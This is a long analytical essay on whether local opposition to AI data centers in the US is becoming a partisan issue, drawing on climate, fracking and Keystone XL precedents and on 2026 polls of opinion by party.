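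In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula disagree with George Marshall, the founder of Climate Outreach, a group that studies how to talk about climate change. They see little evidence that much of the industry's misinformation reached the public directly. Marshall replies that oil companies and libertarian think tanks at least supplied the arguments. He also doubts that messages from the two sides are comparable, since a confident performer with a good story will usually persuade more people than a nervous scientist who gives many caveats.

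These explanations can both be largely right. The industry didn't need to reach voters if it could reach Republican politicians and broadcasters. And a Republican who was annoyed by Al Gore still needed a reason to think Gore was wrong, which the think tanks could provide. But the difference matters for planning a campaign about AI. If industry money was decisive, AI safety groups should worry mainly about how much technology companies will spend, whoever the groups' allies are. If Democratic leaders provoked the backlash, then a famous politician on the left can reduce Republican support for a cause by championing it. Merkley and Stecula's result is therefore a stronger reason for caution about Sanders than about county zoning hearings.

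Climate change may also have been unusually easy to turn into a partisan issue. Egan and Mullin (2023) point out in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republican voters are more likely to live in places and hold jobs that depend on carbon-intensive industries. The usual remedies, taxes and regulation, had also divided Americans long before anyone applied them to carbon. Even so, some Republican state officials supported or led clean-energy policies in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the parties were already moving apart in Washington.

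Climate change was an environmental issue from the beginning, so an alliance with environmental groups did not cause this split. That makes it a weak test of whether AI safety could come to be seen as an environmental issue because of its partners, but a good test of whether early agreement among voters lasts once leaders disagree. On climate change, that agreement lasted only a few years, as the partisan gap grew from roughly zero in 1997 to 11 points by 2001 and 35 by 2008.

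### Fracking: a coalition that won and then split

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. In New York, people across the political spectrum opposed it for many of the reasons people now oppose data centers. They feared for their water supply and disliked the noise, the air pollution and heavy industry in rural areas. Several towns used their zoning powers to keep drilling out, and the state's highest court ruled in June 2014 that they could. That December, the administration of Governor Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat, announced a statewide ban.

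Alex Beauchamp, an organizer at the environmental group Food and Water Watch, worked on that campaign and expected other states to follow. Beauchamp told Grist that the issue slowly became partisan instead. Fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials described the movement as a green plot to undermine energy production and hurt working-class communities. By 2026 only five states had banned fracking. Kamala Harris promised a national ban while running for president in 2019, and Trump was still using the promise against her in 2024.

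Beauchamp is now pushing for a data center moratorium in New York and says it feels like "the early days of the fracking fight". The comparison deserves attention because Beauchamp wants the coalition to last and has seen a similar one fail. But it is an organizer's recollection, and without polls that asked the same question over time, we can't tell whether Republican voters in New York changed their minds or whether Republicans elsewhere, who had never objected to fracking, joined the debate.

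Events in Texas suggest that party leaders can overrule local voters quickly. In November 2014 nearly 59 percent of voters in Denton, a university city in a Republican county, chose to ban fracking within the city limits. Six months later the Republican legislature barred Texas cities from imposing such bans, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the law. But the parties never split completely over fracking. In 2017 Larry Hogan, the Republican governor of Maryland, signed a statewide ban, though Maryland had almost no gas industry to lose.

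In this case residents and environmental groups moved first, a Democratic governor acted on their demand, and industry and Republican officials organized to stop it from spreading. In about five years, a local complaint with support from both parties became a promise in a Democratic presidential campaign. Environmental groups clearly made the accusation of a green plot easier to believe, because many of the campaigners really were environmentalists. It is much less certain that Republicans would have stayed in the coalition without these groups, because gas drilling brought jobs, tax revenue and royalty payments to Republican states, and gas companies would have fought the bans whoever proposed them.

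### Keystone XL: united in Nebraska, divided in Washington

In 2008 the Canadian company TransCanada proposed Keystone XL, a pipeline to carry oil from Alberta's tar sands to Nebraska, where it would connect to existing lines running toward the Gulf Coast. The original route crossed Nebraska's Sandhills, grass-covered dunes above the Ogallala aquifer, which supplies water to farms and homes across the Great Plains. Ranchers feared a leak and resented a foreign company that threatened to use eminent domain, the power to take private land in return for payment. They worked with environmentalists, Native American tribes and a local group called Bold Nebraska. In April 2014 ranchers and tribal members calling themselves the Cowboy Indian Alliance camped together on the National Mall in Washington.

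Their first important ally in office was Nebraska's Republican governor, Dave Heineman, who asked the Obama administration in August 2011 to reject the route through the Sandhills. He objected to the route rather than the pipeline, and approved a revised route in January 2013. Many landowners kept fighting because the new route still crossed their land.

National environmental groups saw the pipeline as a test of whether Obama was serious about climate change, and in the late summer of 2011 the police arrested more than 1,200 people at protests outside the White House. Republicans in Congress supported the pipeline as a source of jobs and cheap energy. In January 2015 every Republican senator who voted backed a bill to approve it, along with nine Democrats. Obama vetoed the bill and later rejected the pipeline. Trump approved it in 2017, and Joe Biden canceled the permit on his first day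 as president in 2021.

The partisan gap over the Keystone XL pipeline roughly doubled between early 2013 and early 2017, almost entirely because Democrats turned against the project. In Pew polls, support for building it fell from just over half of Democrats to fewer than one in five. Among Republicans, it fell only from about eight in ten to about three-quarters.

Of the three cases, Keystone XL is the one where an alliance most plausibly contributed to the partisan split. Environmental groups turned a dispute over land and water into a national cause for Democrats, although Trump probably also pushed Democrats against the pipeline in January 2017, when he invited TransCanada to apply again. But the campaign did not drive away Republicans nationally, because few had opposed the pipeline before. The partisan gap widened while total opposition grew, as the campaigners wanted. This offers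 only limited comfort to AI safety groups, because they hope to keep Republican supporters, whom the pipeline's opponents never had.

The Nebraska coalition survived the national split, and landowners were still challenging the pipeline in court after Trump revived it. But working with environmentalists doesn't seem to have changed how the state voted. Trump won Nebraska by 25 points in 2016 after promising to approve the pipeline. Ranchers could oppose a pipeline on their land without joining the climate movement or leaving the Republican Party. Similarly, a farmer might work with an AI safety group against a nearby data center and still follow the party on whether to regulate AI models.

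### What is different about data centers

In 1997, global warming was a distant problem, and only 9 percent of Americans told Krosnick and his colleagues that it was extremely important to them personally. A data center's harms are easier to notice. Neighbors hear the cooling equipment, and people who live far from the site may blame it for a higher electricity bill. Fracking also had visible local harms, but it still became partisan. However, most Americans don't live above gas-bearing rock, whereas groups are fighting data centers in 49 states.

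Visible harm can also keep politicians working on a local problem after the broader issue has become partisan. Egan and Mullin give the example of Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, who committed billions of dollars to flood protection and wetlands while blocking policies to cut emissions and avoiding any mention of climate change. If the politics of data centers follow the same pattern, Republicans may continue to protect their constituents' water and electricity bills without necessarily doing anything for AI safety.

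Technology executives are also better known than oil executives. "No one can name the CEO of Exxon Mobil," Beauchamp told Grist, but many people know Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman and regard them as villains. In one recent survey, only 7 percent of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. This distrust makes it harder for the industry to present itself as being on the side of ordinary workers, as gas companies did. Most data centers also create few permanent jobs, which adds to the difficulty, although technology companies are spending millions to advertise the jobs they do create. Dislike of the executives could still divide by party, especially if Democrats come to dislike them mainly for their ties to Trump.

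However, the industry could easily portray opposition to data centers as a green plot. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reports that the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed at the end of 2025. Its director of campaigns and politics, Saul Levin, had already begun connecting opponents of data centers with one another, and he turned to that fight after the network closed. Climate organizers are joining these campaigns whether or not AI safety groups do. Staying away might protect an AI safety group's reputation, but the industry would still have environmentalists to blame.

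Finally, many Republican voters turned against data centers before their party's leaders had taken a clear side. Grist reported a survey in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication program, could not recall another chart in which conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. This differs from Keystone XL, which most Republicans outside the affected areas supported. It differs less from fracking in New York, where Beauchamp remembers many Republicans being furious at the start.

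The response of some Republican officials to those voters is the better sign that data centers may be different. Abbott, who in 2015 signed the law that overturned Denton's fracking ban, asked the Texas legislature in 2026 to regulate data centers aggressively.

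## What polls show about data centers and party

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 145 American polls on data centers between January and early November 2026. In most of the national polls that give results by party, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats oppose a data center in their area, and the Democratic majority is larger. But this doesn't settle whether opposition is becoming associated with the left, because the gap between the parties could still be growing.

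### A data center in your area

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18 and asked whether they would favor or oppose a data center in their area to support AI. Among independents, 74 percent were opposed, almost as high a share as among Democrats. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports a wider gap in an online survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed new data centers nearby, based on a survey of 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the results of a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August.

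The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports on a July poll by POLITICO and the polling firm Public First. In that poll, 53 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters.

Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message from August 8 to 13 for Heatmap, a climate and energy news site (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). Net support, the share in support minus the share opposed, was −75 among Democrats, −65 among independents and −43 among Republicans (TechRadar, 2026).

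| Poll (2026) | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research, April | 73–76% | 53–55% | about 20 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| POLITICO, July (within three miles) | 53% of Harris voters | 33% of Trump voters | 20 |
| University of Massachusetts, August | 76% | 52% | 24 |
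| Heatmap, August | net −75 | net −43 | about 16 |

About a third of people in POLITICO's July poll took neither side, so its low figures don't mean that most Trump voters welcomed data centers. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), on the site Electoral-vote.com, gives the poll's totals as 41 percent opposed and 24 percent in support. A quarter of people in the Annenberg survey also took neither side. Only 3 percent of Gallup's respondents had no opinion, which is one reason Gallup's figures are higher for both parties.

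The polls in the table used different questions and samples, and their party subgroups are small, so the table can't be read from top to bottom as a trend. If Gallup reached about 300 people in each party, its 12-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The 24-point gap in the Massachusetts poll is probably about as uncertain, so chance and wording could explain most of the difference between the two gaps.

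Opposition kept rising after the summer. In POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles in October, up from 28 percent in January. In Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, a survey of 1,045 likely voters from November 15 to 17, opposition was 5 points higher than in July. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans who voted in the midterms opposed a data center in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

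### More opposition can come with a wider gap

Opposition to data centers can rise among Republicans while the gap between the parties widens, so the rise alone doesn't show that the issue is staying bipartisan, though news stories often treat it that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opposition rises in one year from 40 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 30 to 60 percent among Republicans. Most people in both parties now oppose data centers, but the partisan gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. If Republican opposition had reached 70 percent instead, the gap would have stayed at 10. The headline "Both parties turn against data centers" would be true in either case.

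Support for data centers fell sharply in Change Research's surveys, but the gap between the parties changed little. In March 2025, 65 percent of voters supported building data centers across the United States and 14 percent opposed it. By April 2026, about 36 percent supported it and 53 percent opposed it. The party figures start in December 2025, when 56 percent of Republican-leaning voters and 33 percent of Democratic-leaning voters supported it. Four months later, those shares were about 50 and 24 percent. The gap went from 23 points to about 26, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

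POLITICO's polls, which cover a later period, give more reason to doubt that the issue will stay bipartisan. According to the Washington Examiner, opposition rose faster among Democrats than among Republicans between January and July. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes as "increasingly sour and politically polarized". Public First, the pollster, also notes in *The opposition to data centers* (2026) that support fell most among Democrats. Because POLITICO repeated the same question, its polls are better evidence of a widening gap than any comparison between different pollsters. The gap may have widened mostly after April, when Change Research's series ends. By then Sanders had introduced his moratorium bill, but Democrats elsewhere were also beginning to campaign on the subject, so we can't tell from the timing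 which mattered more.

We need to halve the gaps between Heatmap's net scores before comparing them with the other gaps. If 85 percent of Democrats oppose a data center and 10 percent support it, their net score is −75. If 69 percent of Republicans oppose it and 26 percent support it, theirs is −43. The scores are 32 points apart, but the shares opposed are only 16 points apart, because a person who switches from opposition to support both lowers the share opposed and raises the share in support.

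Halving is exact only if the same share of each party is undecided, as in this example, where the share is 5 percent. If 11 percent of Republicans were undecided instead, their score of −43 would mean that 66 percent opposed the data center and 23 percent supported it, and the gap in opposition would be 19 points.

### Stopping construction everywhere

Someone can want the country to build data centers and still not want one nearby. In Change Research's April survey, 53 percent of voters opposed building them nationally, 65 percent opposed it in their own area and almost three-quarters opposed it on property near their home. Among Republicans, between 47 and 52 percent supported national construction, depending on whether the question mentioned AI, but just over half opposed construction in their own area.

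Heatmap reports that in a survey of 4,118 registered voters from May 15 to 28, Republicans supported a nationwide moratorium on new AI data centers by 55 to 28 percent, even though the idea came from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Democrats supported it by 66 to 19 percent, so the gap in support was only 11 points.

Republican opinion may have changed between April and May. Respondents could also favor building data centers eventually but want a pause first, perhaps until it is clear who will pay for the electricity. Other polls suggest that Republican support for a halt is real but weak. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans in the state favored a moratorium in August. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll in which more people in each party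 preferred to stop building data centers than to continue. But Morning Consult presented stopping as a way to reduce electricity demand, which gave people a reason to choose it.

These polls don't show how Republicans would respond to a bill with Sanders's name on it. The experiments on party cues suggest that his name would make them like it less.

### Conservatives, Trump loyalists and rural voters

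Grist reports that 53 percent of conservative Republicans oppose local data centers, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. People often cite this difference as evidence that the backlash has its own roots on the right, but it is less solid than its popularity suggests. Grist attributes the figures only to "additional survey data", without a date, a sample size or the wording of the question. The survey is probably from Yale, since Grist quotes Yale's Anthony Leiserowitz talking about the chart of these figures. If it included 250 conservative and 100 moderate Republicans, for example, the 9-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

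An April 2026 survey of 2,070 registered voters for the advocacy group Climate Power (2026) provides some support for the finding. Climate Power's memo on the results lists "less conservative Republicans" among the people who support data centers no matter what powers them.

Loyalty to Trump, by contrast, seems to increase support for data centers. Viral Trends Report (2026), an anonymous blog, reposted an article about a poll from early 2026 in which 55 percent of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans supported a new data center in their area. Only 38 percent of other Trump voters and 36 percent of Harris voters did. The blog is a poor source, but if the figures are right, they are what we would expect if the president's strongest supporters were following his lead. The poll predates most of the rise in opposition, so many of those MAGA Republicans may have changed their minds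 since.

Where voters live matters as well as their party. Rural voters had a net score of −63 in Heatmap's August poll, below the Republican score of −43, although rural areas vote heavily Republican. If 60 percent of rural voters are Republicans, 30 percent are Democrats and 10 percent are independents, and each group had answered as its party did nationally, the rural score would have been about −55. The actual score was 8 points lower, which is equivalent to 4 in every 100 rural voters switching from support to opposition.

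In August the Texas Politics Project found Texas Republicans almost evenly split on data centers in their communities, with 45 percent in support and 43 percent opposed. Rural Texans opposed them by 60 to 25 percent. An AI safety group looking for conservative partners should therefore have a better chance in rural areas than the statewide Republican figures suggest.

### Which party people connect with the issue

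A few polls ask which party people associate with data centers, which measures party coding more directly than asking what people in each party want. In October, POLITICO found that nearly half of Americans considered Republicans the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January, while 44 percent said Democrats were the party that would stop local development. An exit poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

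Earlier in the year, Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll, said that "data centers don't have a partisan friend", according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026). He called the backlash against them the fastest development in 15 years of polling in Wisconsin. Democrats, Republicans and independents were more likely to agree on data centers than on any other issue. But by the autumn, many Americans thought the Republican Party supported data centers.

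This supports the first of the four claims behind the worry, that opposition to data centers is coming to be seen as left-wing. Opposition grew among Republicans while more people came to associate it with Democrats. However, fewer than half of Americans made either connection in October, at the height of an election campaign, and 46 percent did not know where their own House candidate stood.

### Compared with climate change

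The partisan gap on a local data center, 12 to 24 points in these polls, is far smaller than the 54-point gap on whether the effects of global warming have begun. Gallup also asked the 1,000 people in its March survey about a nuclear power plant in their area. 57 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans opposed it, a 14-point gap that is about the same as the one on data centers.

The partisan gap is wider on the environment. In the same survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans said they worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 17 points on strong opposition to a data center in their area (56 and 39 percent). Many Republicans evidently oppose data centers without being especially worried about their environmental impact. An AI safety group therefore has a reason to care how its partners describe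 their cause.

Even so, data centers divide the parties less than other environmental subjects do. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a 2025 poll on AI and several industries with high greenhouse gas emissions. The parties were closest on AI, with a gap of 13 points.

But a modest gap is not necessarily a stable one, as climate change showed after 2001.

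### How firm is Republican opposition?

Polls that ask how strongly people feel give a rough idea of who might change their minds. In Gallup's survey, 63 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center, 39 percent strongly and 24 percent somewhat. Democratic opponents were firmer, with three-quarters of them strongly opposed.

In Barber and Pope's experiment, even among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, a cue from Trump could have an effect equivalent to 11 in every 100 switching sides. A shift of that size toward data centers would reduce Republican opposition in the Gallup survey from 63 to 52 percent, still a narrow majority, and widen the gap between the parties from 12 points to 23, even if no Democrat changed position.

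Trump has already given such a signal, though, with support for data centers that POLITICO describes as "full-throated", and Republicans turned against them anyway. This is better evidence of independence than any single poll answer, because people kept or even adopted their view while their party's leader argued the opposite. It isn't conclusive, because other Republicans were sending different signals and opposition might have risen even more without Trump. A signal against data centers can also have little effect. Texas Republicans were still closely divided in August, two months after Abbott called for regulation.

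Another reason Franklin doubts that opinion has settled is that data centers in Wisconsin had active opponents and almost no visible defenders, and opinion moves much further when people hear only one side. The industry has since begun to respond. According to Heatmap, the industry's main trade group has set up advertising campaigns in at least eight states, and one advertisement aimed at Texans had more than 12 million views on YouTube.

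Some opponents might accept a deal. The University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win them over, and the median answer was $10,000. About a fifth would accept only payments above $1 million. The Rainey Center found that 42 percent of voters said they would be more supportive if a data center improved the electricity grid. Neither result shows what people would do if a company made a real offer, and someone who becomes more supportive may still be opposed. Trump also appears to think financial deals can win opponents over. In October he encouraged developers to pay communities a "dividend", writing that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular" once the two sides struck a financial deal.

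Trump could also turn against data centers. McKenzie Wilson, a strategist at the progressive firm Blue Rose Research, warned Democrats before the midterms that Trump tended to switch sides on unpopular issues. If he did so on data centers, Republicans who follow his lead would join the opposition, and the partisan gap would probably shrink.

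## Which arguments against data centers appeal to the left, and which to the right

In a poll, a climate activist and a farmer with a shallow well both count as opponents of a data center. But if a campaign mostly gives the activist's reasons in public, conservatives may come to see it as a left-wing cause even while they agree with its demand. The usual lists of left-wing and right-wing objections mostly describe what politicians and campaigners say, which doesn't always match voters' concerns.

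### Tax breaks and electricity bills

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* gives a widely quoted list of objections by party. It covers disputes in 28 states from May 2024 to March 2025 and draws on public statements by elected officials in districts with large proposals. Of the officials who opposed a project, 55 percent were Republicans. Republicans often objected to tax incentives and strain on the electricity grid, while Democrats focused on environmental damage and the use of resources. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026, Data Center Watch's list of Republican objections included a lack of transparency, property values, utility rates and changes to an area's identity.

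Data Center Watch doesn't say how many officials gave each reason. The Republican majority also partly reflects where companies build, since most large projects are in Republican states. According to Exponent (2025), the AI firm 10a Labs funds Data Center Watch. The firm provides research and analysis, so it may benefit if companies think political risk is worth studying.

Republican voters are about as likely as Democratic voters to name tax breaks among their main concerns about data centers. In the April 2026 survey for Climate Power, which promotes clean energy, 22 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats chose generous tax breaks as one of their three greatest concerns about a local data center (Global Strategy Group, *Data Center Survey Analysis*, 2026). Higher utility costs came first in both parties, chosen by 38 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats. The main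 sample probably included about 450 Democrats and 430 Republicans, so differences of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

Campaigners on the left also attack the tax breaks. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* argues that the promised jobs don't justify the breaks, because a facility can operate with only a few dozen employees. Republican officials may emphasize taxes so that they can oppose a project without sounding like environmentalists.

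Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), also commissioned by Climate Power, used a different method and got a slightly different result. Its 3,034 participants saw random pairs of statements and chose the more concerning one in each. Conservatives chose higher utility costs in 67 percent of the pairs that included them, and liberals in 62 percent. Conservatives also chose power outages more often than liberals did (62 to 56 percent).

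But Blue Rose must have left some less popular statements out of its published list. Every time one statement wins a matchup, another loses, so all the statements together should average about 50 percent. The 11 published statements average 54 percent among liberals and 57 percent among conservatives, so liberals must have chosen the missing ones more often than conservatives did. None of the 11 is about climate change or how much water data centers use, so those concerns may be among the missing ones.

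It is also unclear which groups the columns describe. In March, Blue Rose Research published the same figures for another client, America Is All In, but labeled the columns Harris, swing and Trump voters instead of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The groups overlap heavily, so the general pattern should hold either way.

People who name a concern in a survey may not oppose a project because of it. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling that suggests many Americans care less about how data centers might affect power bills than about how they might affect community life. Higher bills may be the easiest complaint for both parties to express, even when many opponents mainly dislike what a huge windowless building would do to their town.

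### Carbon, pollution and billionaires

Carbon emissions divide voters much more than electricity bills do. In Blue Rose's February survey of 5,428 people, 62 percent of liberals and 36 percent of conservatives opposed a nearby AI data center powered by fossil fuels. When the power came from wind or solar, 26 percent of liberals and 31 percent of conservatives were opposed.

Global Strategy Group found something similar in April, when it asked the same people about a local data center with and without clean energy.

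| Group | Opposed, no power source mentioned | Opposed, wind and solar instead of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 47% | 23% |
| Republicans who don't identify as MAGA | 46% | 31% |
| MAGA Republicans | 40% | 35% |

In both polls, opposition to data centers that run on clean energy leans slightly Republican. If developers powered their data centers with enough solar energy, Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to stop opposing them, and the remaining opponents would look less left-wing.

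Climate Power had an obvious interest in this result. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo on the April survey, urges officials to promote wind and solar and suggests ways to attack Trump. The answers also reflected more than concern about carbon. When the data center ran on clean energy, the share of people who expected it to help data privacy or have no effect on it rose from 45 to 53 percent, although the source of electricity has nothing to do with privacy. The word "clean" may have made people think better of the whole project, or some may have been more willing to give an opinion the second time.

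The argument that data centers pollute poor and Black neighborhoods comes mainly from civil rights and environmental groups. In 2025, for example, the civil rights organization NAACP threatened to sue Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines at a data center in Memphis near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. In the April survey, 24 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans chose air pollution as a top concern, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

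Black voters nationally were more favorable to data centers than voters overall. Of the 380 Black voters Global Strategy Group interviewed, 42 percent supported a data center in their community and 35 percent opposed it, compared with 35 percent in favor and 44 percent opposed among all voters. These figures are weak evidence about people who live next to gas turbines, but they suggest that this argument has not yet turned Black voters in general against data centers. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a consultancy's report based on seven cases, finds that communities that successfully oppose projects are slightly whiter than the country as a whole.

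Whether criticism of powerful technology companies sounds left-wing depends on how people phrase it. Blue Rose found that 88 percent of Harris voters and 41 percent of Trump voters thought America was "rigged for the elite". But it also found that 72 percent of Harris voters and 68 percent of Trump voters said a small group of private tech companies should not be left alone to decide how AI develops.

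Attacking billionaires wasn't especially effective at winning votes, either. Blue Rose tested messages for candidates for governor. One about standing up to "Trump and his billionaire donors" over data centers raised support by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for one about keeping humans in charge of high-stakes decisions. Naming Trump probably made the first message less appealing to his voters.

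Conservatives can also direct anti-elite anger at professionals rather than billionaires. In *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers*, the energy writer Robert Bryce ranks a cultural revolt against the "lanyard class" of professionals as the first reason. A progressive organizer and a rural Republican might both resent the people behind a data center but disagree about which group is worse.

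### Degrowth

Degrowth is the view that rich economies should deliberately shrink their use of energy and materials. In *Less Is More* (2020), the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that economic growth keeps increasing demand for energy and materials even as efficiency improves, because companies use the savings to produce and sell more. Clean energy then has to meet the rising demand as well as replace fossil fuels, which makes it harder to cut emissions in time.

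Hickel therefore wants rich countries to plan cuts in the production of less necessary goods, such as SUVs and products designed to wear out quickly. They would also expand public services and shorten the working week, so that people could live well without higher total output. Poor countries could still increase production to meet people's needs. Hickel distinguishes this from a recession, in which output falls without a plan and people lose their jobs.

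Hickel's reasoning implies that running data centers on clean energy would solve only part of the problem. A solar farm that powers a new data center can't also replace a coal plant, and the servers still require minerals, land and water. Someone who accepts this reasoning would first ask whether people need what the data center produces.

Clean power alone should not satisfy supporters of degrowth, so opposition to clean-powered data centers is a rough test of how common degrowth is among opponents. In April only 23 percent of Democrats opposed a local data center powered by wind and solar, and many of them were probably worried about noise or bills. Global Strategy Group also found that 17 percent of all voters opposed clean-powered data centers every time it asked. These voters leaned Republican by 20 points, so they probably include few followers of Hickel. Some may just dislike wind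 and solar farms.

Blue Rose also asked whether AI and data centers would keep growing "no matter what", so that the government needed to invest in more energy. Among Harris voters, 67 percent said this was true and 11 percent said false. The question combined a prediction with a recommendation, so some people may have agreed only with the prediction. Even so, if many Harris voters supported degrowth, more of them would probably have answered "false".

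Broader environmental arguments don't dominate local meetings either. For *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) used an AI model to classify what people said about data centers at 1,707 local government meetings. Sustainability, a category that included climate change, came up less often than taxes, water or land use, and air quality came up least.

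Nobody appears to have counted how often critics accuse opponents of data centers of supporting degrowth, so we can't say how much more common the accusation is than actual support for degrowth. The accusation is easy to make because a demand to stop building everywhere can sound like opposition to growth, whatever the reason for it. Food and Water Watch, for example, wants a moratorium on all new data centers nationwide, according to the AI Now Institute. But a majority of Republicans in Heatmap's May survey also supported a national moratorium, and very few of them can have wanted the economy to shrink.

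### Land, local consent and technology companies

Conservatives worry somewhat more than liberals about land and local consent, though both groups chose statements about these concerns more than half the time in Blue Rose's matchups. Conservatives chose the statement about pressure on local governments to give up farmland or public land 63 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for liberals. For the statement about officials approving projects without meaningful input from residents, the figures were 61 and 54 percent.

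People can also want to protect the same land for different reasons. Hujber, writing for SSTI, an organization that promotes technology-based economic development, quotes a description of Michigan opponents who fear "lost farmland and destroyed habitat". Farmers and conservationists could both oppose a data center on those grounds.

Property rights give conservatives a weaker argument against a data center than against its power line, because the owner of the site may want to sell. *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes a Utah commissioner who said landowners "can do what they would like to do with their property", and criticizes the growing number of local officials who abandon property rights to side with opponents. Developers usually buy the site from a willing seller, but a utility may be able to use eminent domain to take a strip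 of someone else's farm for the transmission line. A conservative could therefore oppose the power line without opposing the data center.

Two other conservative objections concern the technology industry more than its buildings. In *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021), Republican senator Josh Hawley accuses the largest companies of censoring conservatives and having too much power over public life. In *Dark Aeon* (2023), Joe Allen, a contributor to Steve Bannon's program *War Room*, attacks transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human biology, partly from a Christian point of view. Neither Global Strategy Group nor Blue Rose listed censorship or transhumanism among the concerns people could choose, so we can't tell from their surveys how many opponents share these objections. But both can apply to AI even if a data center is quiet and its owner pays for its electricity,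 so they could be useful to an AI safety group that wants conservative partners.

People's reactions to a proposed data center may also reflect their views of the AI industry. In a randomized experiment, the University of Virginia compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treat a proposed data center as a chance to pass judgment on the AI industry. If so, a developer can't remove all the opposition by making the building quieter.

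### Secret deals

Both the left and the right complain about secrecy. Republican officials object to a lack of transparency, and Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken* celebrates voters in Festus, Missouri, who removed four council members after the council "snuck" data center plans through. Companies do often choose sites and negotiate incentives confidentially before residents hear about a project, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026). By the time of the public hearing, the company may already have bought land and signed contracts, so residents can feel that officials are asking their opinion too late.

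*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) found the same complaint on Reddit. The researchers collected 798 posts about data centers and used an AI model to label each one as in favor, against or neither. They then grouped the model's short explanations of why 243 of the posts were against data centers. About 43 percent of these posts were about the use of scarce resources, 34 percent were about secrecy and disputed approvals, 13 percent were political calls to stop construction, and 8 percent were about who benefits and who pays.

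The method favors the largest category, concern about resources such as water and electricity, because the researchers told the model to label any post expressing that concern as opposition, even if its writer would have accepted a data center with better cooling. Reddit users aren't representative of affected communities, some posts came from Canada, and Koyama and colleagues did not record users' political parties. Koyama works for Carollo Engineers, a firm that specializes in water.

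Seven posts that opposed data centers and contained the phrase "Bernie Sanders" drew about 60,000 upvotes and comments in total, more than the opposing posts containing any other phrase the researchers ranked. This is the most useful result for judging which party people associate with opposition to data centers. Most opposing posts were about resources or how officials approve projects, but someone who read only the most popular ones could easily have concluded that the opposition was Sanders's cause.

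### The arguments sorted

The table classifies each argument by its appeal to voters where polls allow it, and otherwise by who makes it.

| Argument | Leaning | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | Left | 62% of liberals and 36% of conservatives oppose a data center powered by fossil fuels | Blue Rose Research |
| Air pollution | Slightly left | Top concern for 24% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans | Global Strategy Group |
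| Pollution in poor and Black neighborhoods | Left among campaigners | Black voters support a local data center by 42% to 35% | Global Strategy Group |
| An economy rigged for the elite | Left | 88% of Harris voters and 41% of Trump voters agree | Blue Rose Research |
| Tech companies' control of AI | Both | 72% of Harris voters and 68% of Trump voters object | Blue Rose Research |
| Degrowth | Left, but apparently rare | 11% of Harris voters reject a statement that AI requires investment in more energy | Blue Rose Research |
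| Loss of farmland and public land | Slightly right | Wins 63% of matchups among conservatives and 56% among liberals | Blue Rose Research |
| Lack of local consent | Slightly right | Wins 61% of matchups among conservatives and 54% among liberals | Blue Rose Research |
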